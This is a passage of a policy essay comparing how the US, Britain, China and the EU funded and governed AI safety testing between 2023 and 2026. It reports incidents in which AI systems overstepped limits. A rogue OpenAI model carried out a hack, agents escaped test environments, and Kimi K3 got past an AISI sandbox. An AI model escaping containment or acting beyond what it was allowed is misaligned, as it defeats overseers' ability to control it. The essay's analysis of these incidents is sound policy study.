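In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell quotes Lutnick as saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But Lutnick also said the center would keep commercial AI systems secure. In September, the center published tests of DeepSeek's models, which it found much easier to hijack than American ones.

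DeepSeek may have affected the center mainly by giving it a job the new administration valued, exposing flaws in Chinese models. That work helped the country compete, whereas examining American models for dangers made the center look like a future regulator. The White House now considered the threat from rivals high and the hazard from AI low. If the president alone had set the budget, the theory would predict a cut.

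Congress did not share all of the administration's views. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although senior administration officials had supported the ban. Congress also kept the center's maximum funding unchanged for fiscal 2026.

### Mythos and the center's bad spring

Anthropic's Mythos model raised the White House's estimate of the hazard in the spring of 2026. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive about the model on 17 April. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes her as receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. In early May the center signed agreements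 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China.

The change was uneven. Later that month, hours before a planned announcement, Trump postponed signing an order that would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, CyberScoop reported. On 2 June he signed a different order, which directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber security agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

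Meanwhile the center was losing leaders and influence. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of AI. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fall resigned on 20 July and that the head of the center's parent agency took over as acting director.

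In June officials also told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, describes the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the June order, and as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. In November ABC News reported that the center had not resumed publishing.

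One reason for some secrecy is that a report on an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker. But the center could publish a report once the company has fixed the flaw, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The Cold War cases also suggest that governments fix dangers faster when outsiders know about them.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wanted to beat China, objected to the pause. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains a letter asking the White House to let the center publish again. Budd argued that the center's reports help American researchers and developers, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported testing out of the same fear of China that had given Lutnick's department a reason to avoid regulation.

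### The fight over $20 million

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, rename the center again and commission a study on moving it to another part of the government. Obernolte thought the center would have too many duties for the money. Roll Call reports that he offered his $100 million amendment and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

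The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million. But he said Congress should authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill" and promised to work with the sponsors on the figure.

Transformer gives a different reason for the missing money. Two people familiar with the talks said a House rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule keeps a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. The two accounts may describe the same events, since members can discuss an amendment they know the rules will block. If Transformer's sources are right, the withdrawal is weak evidence of opinion on the Science Committee, because the Appropriations Committee set the limit that blocked the larger amendments.

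The chairman and the sponsor both said that the program was too small, so elites probably did not agree that little was needed, even though a unanimous vote for a small program would normally suggest that they did.

A dispute over state laws had already damaged the best chance of getting $100 million for testing. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had put that sum in a much larger draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft included a preemption provision, under which federal law would override state laws, and most Democrats thought it went too far. Transformer says the provision all but killed the draft's chances in that Congress. The money for testing could therefore stall even if almost no one opposed testing.

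House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, more than five weeks into fiscal 2027, ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

### From "hoax" to accord

In July 2026 a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of the House responded with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

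More incidents followed, and by September members of both parties were alarmed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democratic senator Adam Schiff doubted that all his colleagues had been listening to the warnings (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

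On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later he hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". He signed a one-page safety accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, represented by Elon Musk. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord had no penalties or timetable.

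It is hard to tell what Trump believed. Some of the most alarming incidents predated the "hoax" remark, so they cannot by themselves explain what changed in two weeks. Pressure from Congress and the approaching midterm elections are plausible reasons. The voluntary accord is weak evidence of concern about the hazard, because the government gave up nothing for it.

In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). One of the group's purposes is to prevent "overregulation," according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Another leader, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Stan points out that the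 group has no legal authority or budget of its own.

The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to report on cyber security, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of AI models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The request about model control suggests that officials were now considering more than misuse by hackers.

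The testing center was also moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in November that the arrangement was informal. Political appointees could change or suppress findings, as critics feared, and better access to Trump could also bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, as others hoped.

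On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

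### Three bills with different testers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Rules for release |
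|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | independent organizations | no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | independent organizations | government approval required |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | government evaluators inside the companies | models must meet government standards |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The testing center could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties by acting in unintended ways. Hashim and colleagues say the Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would start only after 18 months.

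Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, gave reasons that did not depend on the risk of catastrophe. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she says that companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, and that Utah should remain free to set its own safeguards.

State laws remain the hardest issue to negotiate. Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July with Trahan's support. It was meant to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although the two are still talking. A bill that satisfies Democrats on state laws may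 lose the Republican support it needs.

### More public money, or a bill for the companies?

Under the counting rules, the accord and the task force add nothing to American safety investment. The companies will pay for the auditors and internal teams, and the government has not announced any funding to check their work.

Making companies pay puts the cost on those who create the hazard and avoids the economic damage of raising the money through taxes (*λ* in the benchmark). Total spending on safety could rise even if public spending stays the same. However, an auditor has a reason to please the client that chose it and pays its fees. The accord as published gives officials no power to choose the tests, check the results or penalize a company, so for now the government is depending on companies more than delegating to them.

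The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also leave most testing to outside organizations, but officials would need enough skill to judge the testers' work. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do much more of the testing itself. If it placed ten evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the accord, at a full cost of $600,000 each, it would spend $36 million a year, more than three times the center's budget. Even at $300,000 each, the total would be $18 million, nearly all of the $20 million in Obernolte's bill. Passing such a law without a large appropriation would produce the gap between promises and spending that the theory predicts for states with weak capacity.

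### What the three factors predicted

The table omits the rival threat because the White House rated it high at all four dates. Capacity was *conditional* throughout because testers depended on voluntary access.

| Date | Hazard, as the White House saw it | Elites | Predicted budget for the center | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | high | split over the remedy | none or a small one | up to $10 million |
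| June 2025 | low | White House and Congress split over the hazard | same as last year | up to $10 million |
| June 2026 | high for cyberattacks, unclear for the rest | split over the remedy | same as last year | still $10 million in November |
| November 2026 | disputed among officials | split over the hazard and the remedy | less than 20 percent change in the next full-year budget | not yet known |

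The factors predicted the budget no better than the much simpler rule that it stays the same. The rating of elites as divided in June 2025 is also open to challenge. If members of Congress had deferred to the White House on safety, the theory would have predicted a cut and been wrong. Anyone who already knows the budget when rating elites will be tempted to call them divided.

Only the last row is a forecast. Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues, but Trump can still veto their bills. Each side may gain from the other's failure. The dispute over state laws has lasted about a year and a half, through work on two annual budgets, which is long enough to count as fragmentation. If the center's budget jumps instead, the forecast will be wrong, and the incidents of 2026 will look like the loss of the Thresher or the Apollo fire.

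### Which explanation fits best

Fear of China helps explain the administration's dislike of rules, but it explains the budget poorly. American leaders feared China in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so this fear cannot explain why the White House moved toward testing in May 2026 or why it later accepted outside auditors. The fear also gave the center some protection, as the DeepSeek tests and Budd's letter show.

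**Weak capacity** is the least convincing explanation. The center is small, but many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year of the Genesis Mission, so the government can set up AI programs quickly when its leaders want to. The government could also coerce Anthropic. The center's vacancies resulted from higher-level decisions at least as much as from any shortage of candidates.

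However, Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have missed these flaws or reported its findings in secret.

**Low perceived hazard** explains the new mission of 2025 well, but by 2026 a narrow view of the hazard is a more accurate description. Bessent worried about banks, and the June order assigned the measurement of cyber abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber security agency. Those are the right offices if the main fear is hacking. An official who also feared engineered pandemics or a loss of control would have had more reason to strengthen the Commerce Department's center, which can examine all of these dangers.

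Lobbying affected the form of the response more than the size of the testing budget, since a company can want competent testers and still resist giving them power over its products. The companies had asked Congress to make the institute permanent in 2024, and ABC News reports that OpenAI has since called for more money for the center. Schiff was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would have been much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder for the government to stop a dangerous release.

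**Elite division** best explains why funding did not change. The Science Committee wanted more than $20 million, but the appropriators' ceiling blocked this, and the larger bill stalled over state laws. In the White House, Cairncross clashed with Bessent, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council kept promoting the industry-friendly position of David Sacks, the former AI adviser. The fight over who should review models also left the center with little protection.

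But not every conflict was about policy. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the loss of Anthropic's models in June partly to personal hostility between the company and officials. Burns's dismissal as the center's director may have had a similar cause, but the coding scheme has no category for personal hostility. Division also cannot explain why Biden's officials, who had fewer such quarrels, never asked for much money.

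### The case for a light touch

The administration says on its official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that America is in a race and intends to win. It argues that whoever builds the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. On this view, a rule that slows American companies also reduces American influence over how everyone else uses AI. A White House official told Axios in June that innovation was the "number one priority," even as the government was taking Anthropic's models offline.

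The autumn accord gives this argument some support. Its first deadlines came about three months after the signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it. Models could change so much in that time that detailed rules might require the wrong tests. Companies could revise voluntary controls in a few weeks. The NSA may also be better than a small standards office at judging whether a model could help a foreign government break into a power grid.

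Critics reply that companies decide how far their voluntary promises go. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that agency cuts, contradictory aims and outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. It cites the abrupt ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

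A government can reject heavy rules and still pay for good tests. It needs them even more if it relies on voluntary action, because it has to know when that action is failing. The flat budget and the halt to public reports therefore count against the administration's case, unless the testing has moved to the NSA. If the classified program has substantial money and staff and covers more than cyberattacks, the United States is investing more than the center's budget suggests. Congressional intelligence committees could check this without publishing the details.

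The auditors will provide a second test. Critics doubt that voluntary oversight can make a company delay a profitable model when an auditor finds a serious problem, so a delay would be evidence against them. If the company releases the model anyway and the White House does nothing, that would support the critics. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies have not agreed to a date by which the auditors must finish, so Congress may have to write its next budget before the outcome is known.

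## Britain, China and the European Union

The United States has the world's leading AI companies, a divided political class and a strong fear of China, and any of these could explain its flat testing budget. Three other governments have a different mix. Britain has little prospect of winning the AI race and a prime minister who usually controls Parliament. China has a powerful state afraid of falling behind. The European Union can write laws for 27 countries but has little money of its own.

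### An institute that outlasted its founders

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created AISI in November 2023 by turning a temporary taskforce into a permanent institute. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research, while the science department kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services. AISI therefore never had to promote the technology it was testing.

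The science minister, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). She meant surprise at the technology itself, whereas the surprise in 1957 came from a rival. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise", and loss of control was among its first four testing priorities. Ministers also hoped it would deepen Britain's stake in a strategically important technology. They gave it no power over companies and no responsibility for decisions about releasing models. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak committed to investing in safe AI for the rest of the decade, though he could not bind his successors to do so.

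Labour won the July 2024 election after promising to go further. Its manifesto pledged binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Transformer reported that Peter Kyle, the incoming technology secretary, had also said Labour would give AISI a basis in law and make companies release their safety data. The new government kept the institute, evidently by choice, since within weeks it shelved the supercomputer it had inherited from the Conservatives.

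In February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, saw the two decisions as hints of an American-style push for innovation with fewer rules. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), saw a turn toward military uses of AI. The UK government's stated reason, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

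Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). This was only partly true, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test. But the work on loss of control continued. In the same statement, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI then started the Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million for work on keeping AI controllable, according to the UK government. The American testing center was renamed four months after AISI, but only AISI also got a large budget.

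Labour's promised law did not appear. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A minister in the House of Lords gave a similar answer that October (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

By the autumn of 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister, the third since AISI's founding, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had a seat in the cabinet. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government was taking recent alarming predictions from AI companies and their employees "extremely seriously". *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Narayan called a breach of Britain's cyber defenses "likely, if not inevitable" and told developers not to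 release systems whose risks they could not control.

The extra £120 million for AISI came less than two weeks after that speech. HM Treasury said the money would help Britain stay at the forefront of understanding AI and develop technical standards. The same announcement promised to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Hürriyet Daily News links the funding to growing concern about cyberattacks, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

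The three factors fit this history. Successive governments took the hazard seriously, the ministers who controlled the budget agreed to pay for testing, and AISI could recruit more than a hundred technical experts. The theory predicts that spending will last and will jump after a shock. If the new money covers three or four years, it raises AISI's annual budget by at least half.

### Agreement, or less to lose?

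A simpler explanation is that a country that isn't going to win the AI race gives up little by being cautious. Narayan came close to saying so at Labour's conference in September 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports the minister's claim that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese cites, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, since a developer who copies material without a license risks a lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

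The benchmark formula shows how much work this explanation would have to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost Britain a fifth of what it would cost the United States, roughly in line with population. Suppose also that the two countries differ in only one other respect, *d*, the harm each dollar of safety spending does by helping a rival. If *d* is zero for Britain, its best budget is larger than the American one only when

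(1/5) / 1.3 > 1 / (1.3 + *d*),

which means that the American *d* must be above 5.2. Each dollar for testing would have to do more than five dollars' worth of harm in the race. That is hard to believe of an office that no company has to obey. American leaders might believe it anyway, but then the explanation would be their belief and not their country's position.

Canada is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because it too is outside the lead race but planned to give its safety institute only about a tenth of AISI's budget. Having little to lose may make a safety budget easier for a government to approve, but it doesn't explain why the government would want one.

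Britain did have such a reason, because a country that depends on foreign models needs to know what they can do, and a respected testing body gets early access to them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Another speaker pointed out that the White House had then given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen. Britain's capacity is therefore still *conditional*, since its access depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

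Testing also gives Britain diplomatic influence. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems. Burnham plans to make AI a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China. These benefits make *d* negative in the formula because safety spending improves Britain's position.

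The lack of a law suggests that British agreement has limits. Ministers agreed to fund tests, which the companies mostly welcome, but could not settle on binding rules, which might drive away investment or lose the companies' goodwill. Narayan said there was no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", though in October the minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Under the coding rules, British elites agree to act on the testing budget but are split over the remedy on legislation. Their agreement explains why the budget lasted, but they may have agreed so easily because nobody powerful in Britain stood to lose from funding the tests.

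### What China says about losing control

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since September 2024, when the country's internet regulator oversaw the release of an AI safety framework. It included the possibility that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says that a third version, in September 2026, warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

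The frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties of their own. Officials were more specific about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, they asked developers to better detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for monitoring AI risks, and the government is preparing a broader law.

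At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. He could say this without fearing a catastrophe. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Leaders with that view could write careful rules while thinking the remaining danger is small.

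China has no single body like AISI. In February 2025, several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds models. Another Shanghai laboratory tested five leading downloadable models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of an AISI test environment, so the problem is not confined to American models.

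Chinese companies published little about safety until recently. Thorbecke cites an analysis in which only about 31 of 857 model releases (3.6 percent) came with a safety report from the developer. In the autumn of 2026, the technology company Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model that included outside tests for severe risks, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to examine whether one of its systems could escape human control. This spending is private, but it may partly reflect official wishes, because the Chinese state can put heavy pressure on companies.

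### How Beijing answered calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. The state newspaper Global Times attacked the company's appeals as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported. Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

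This suspicion has some basis. If both countries stopped at once, the United States would keep its lead, and American controls on chip sales would still make it harder for China to catch up. But the reply to Anthropic does not show that Beijing thinks AI is safe, since the third safety framework appeared in the same month. Chinese leaders seem willing to adopt precautions that cause little delay, but unwilling to accept a delay that might leave their country permanently in second place. The models of racing states predict similar behavior from a country that fears losing.

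The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of a different danger that September, arguing that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Because this hazard comes from the rival, it could count on either side of the coding scheme. A government with this fear might spend heavily to defend its networks without doing more to control its own models.

China's fear of falling behind may also be less focused on a single goal than participants in the American debate assume. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If Chinese leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most powerful model, they give up less by being cautious with such models.

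### Safe for the party, or safe from accidents

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and much of what the government regulates under that name is speech. Rules issued in 2023 require public AI services to respect "core socialist values". In February 2024 a government standards committee told companies to keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and to ensure that their models refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions they should not answer.

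China's early AI rules mostly protected the regime, and accident prevention became much more prominent from 2024 onward. The early rules would not stop an AI agent from deleting a hospital's records by mistake, for example, but the 2026 agent guidelines would at least call for the developer to detect the error and recover from it.

The party also has a selfish reason to prevent accidents. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, argues that a one-party state will not tolerate AI agents that break into government systems, and that developers whose agents did so could face personal legal trouble. That makes Chinese safety rules more believable, because they don't depend on goodwill toward the rest of the world. But the same desire for control could lead officials to hide an accident, as Soviet officials did at Sverdlovsk, and foreigners would then hear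 about it late or not at all.

The theory predicts lasting safety spending in a capable, united state that fears both dangers. Outsiders cannot check this for China because the government publishes no AI safety budget. The security services keep their accounts secret, and even an official total for AI *anquan* would mix censorship with accident prevention. Elite agreement is almost as hard to verify, since a dispute between ministries might never become public. China's growing body of rules is consistent with the theory but does not show how much the state spends on safety.

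### Why the EU chose law

The EU's budget is about 1 percent of its members' combined income, while the American federal government spends more than 20 percent of the country's. All 27 members have to agree on the EU's long-term budget, but most laws need only a majority in the European Parliament and the support of 15 members representing at least 65 percent of the population. A few reluctant governments can therefore block spending much more easily than regulation. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that European institutions prefer regulation because their budget is limited and companies pay most of the costs of regulation.

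This is the opposite of what happened in interwar France, where divided leaders found it easier to buy weapons than to choose a policy. Whether spending or policy decisions stall depends partly on the voting rules.

The AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, covers much more than the law Labour promised in Britain. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among those risks. Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, score loan applications or run medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible.

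EU member states disagreed from the start about the rules for powerful AI models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral. They accepted binding rules in a compromise with the European Parliament that December.

The law gives the EU a stronger right to examine models than Britain or the United States has, but the EU still needs people with the expertise to use it. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in evaluating dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This is far less than AISI receives in a year, although it excludes the salaries of the Commission's staff. The EU's capacity is *secure* for legal access but at best *conditional* for expertise.

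### The delay of 2026: retreat or correction?

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices moved to August 2028.

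There is a good case that the EU gave way to competitive pressure. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report for the Commission that partly blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Draghi then called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer, and the Commission proposed delaying those rules that November.

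The United States was pushing in the same direction. In Paris, Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Sebastian Mallaby, a historian of Google DeepMind, expects that Europe will have to follow the American lead, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). If American threats were decisive, though, the EU was yielding to a powerful partner rather than cutting corners to win a race.

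The other reading is that the EU was correcting an over-response to the hazard. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the European bodies writing them were badly behind schedule. Without those standards, a hospital supplier might have spent a great deal on lawyers and still not known whether its product was legal. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that the duties would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value, but unclear rules could have cost much more without making anyone safer.

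Postponing the duties makes most sense if they were sound but the standards weren't ready, though in that case people will go without protection for another 16 months. If the duties were excessive, delay was an odd remedy, because most of the same burden will arrive in 2027. Competitiveness worries probably explain why governments waited instead of putting more effort into finishing the standards or issuing temporary guidance.

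As with British rearmament, how the EU uses the extra time will be better evidence than the delay itself of whether it is correcting its policy or retreating from it. If the standards are ready and the duties begin in December 2027, the delay will look more like a correction. A second postponement after the standards are ready would look like a retreat.

The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because it left the duties for the most powerful models in place. The delay also fits the theory badly, because divided elites should have struggled to change an existing law, yet the EU amended this one within about eight months of the Commission's proposal. European leaders disagreed about how to regulate AI, but enough of them agreed to postpone the high-risk rules.

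### Four governments compared

The table gives the ratings for late 2026. The American column repeats those reached earlier.

| | Britain | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival threat | moderate, mainly fear of dependence | high | high, mainly economic | high |
| Hazard | high | high in official documents | high in law, but competing with growth | disputed |
| Elites | agree on testing, split over a law | no visible split | split over the remedy, agreed on the delay | split over the hazard and the remedy |
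| Capacity | conditional | secure for domestic models | secure legal access, conditional expertise | conditional |
| Prediction | lasting spending and a jump after the shock | lasting spending | delay and a token budget | little change in the budget |
| Result | lasting spending and a jump | more rules, spending unknown | binding law, little money, some duties postponed | flat budget so far |

Elite agreement distinguishes Britain from the United States better than the other two factors do. The closest comparison is the period after November 2023, when Biden's and Sunak's officials both took the hazard seriously and both depended on voluntary access to models. AISI's planned annual budget is about $70 million larger than the American center's. Roughly $40 million of that gap exists because Congress refused Biden's request. The other $30 million exists because the request itself was modest,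 which elite division may also partly explain.

Leaders' beliefs explain less of the difference between the four governments in 2026, because officials in all of them now talk about AI escaping human control. Beliefs better explain changes over time, such as the American center's new mission in 2025 and the British increase a year later. Capacity explains the form of a response better than its size. Britain built a testing body, while the EU, which has strong legal powers but little money, wrote a law that would have companies bear the cost of compliance.

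Four cases are too few to settle the matter, because three factors with two values each give eight combinations and these cases cover at most four. The only two with comparable budgets, Britain and the United States, also differ in size, constitution and share of the AI industry. Above all, Britain's elites agree on testing, but Britain also has less to lose because it isn't leading the race, so either factor could explain its response. Separating the two requires a country near the front of the race whose elites agree that the hazard is serious. China may be such a country, but it doesn't publish the budget needed for the comparison.
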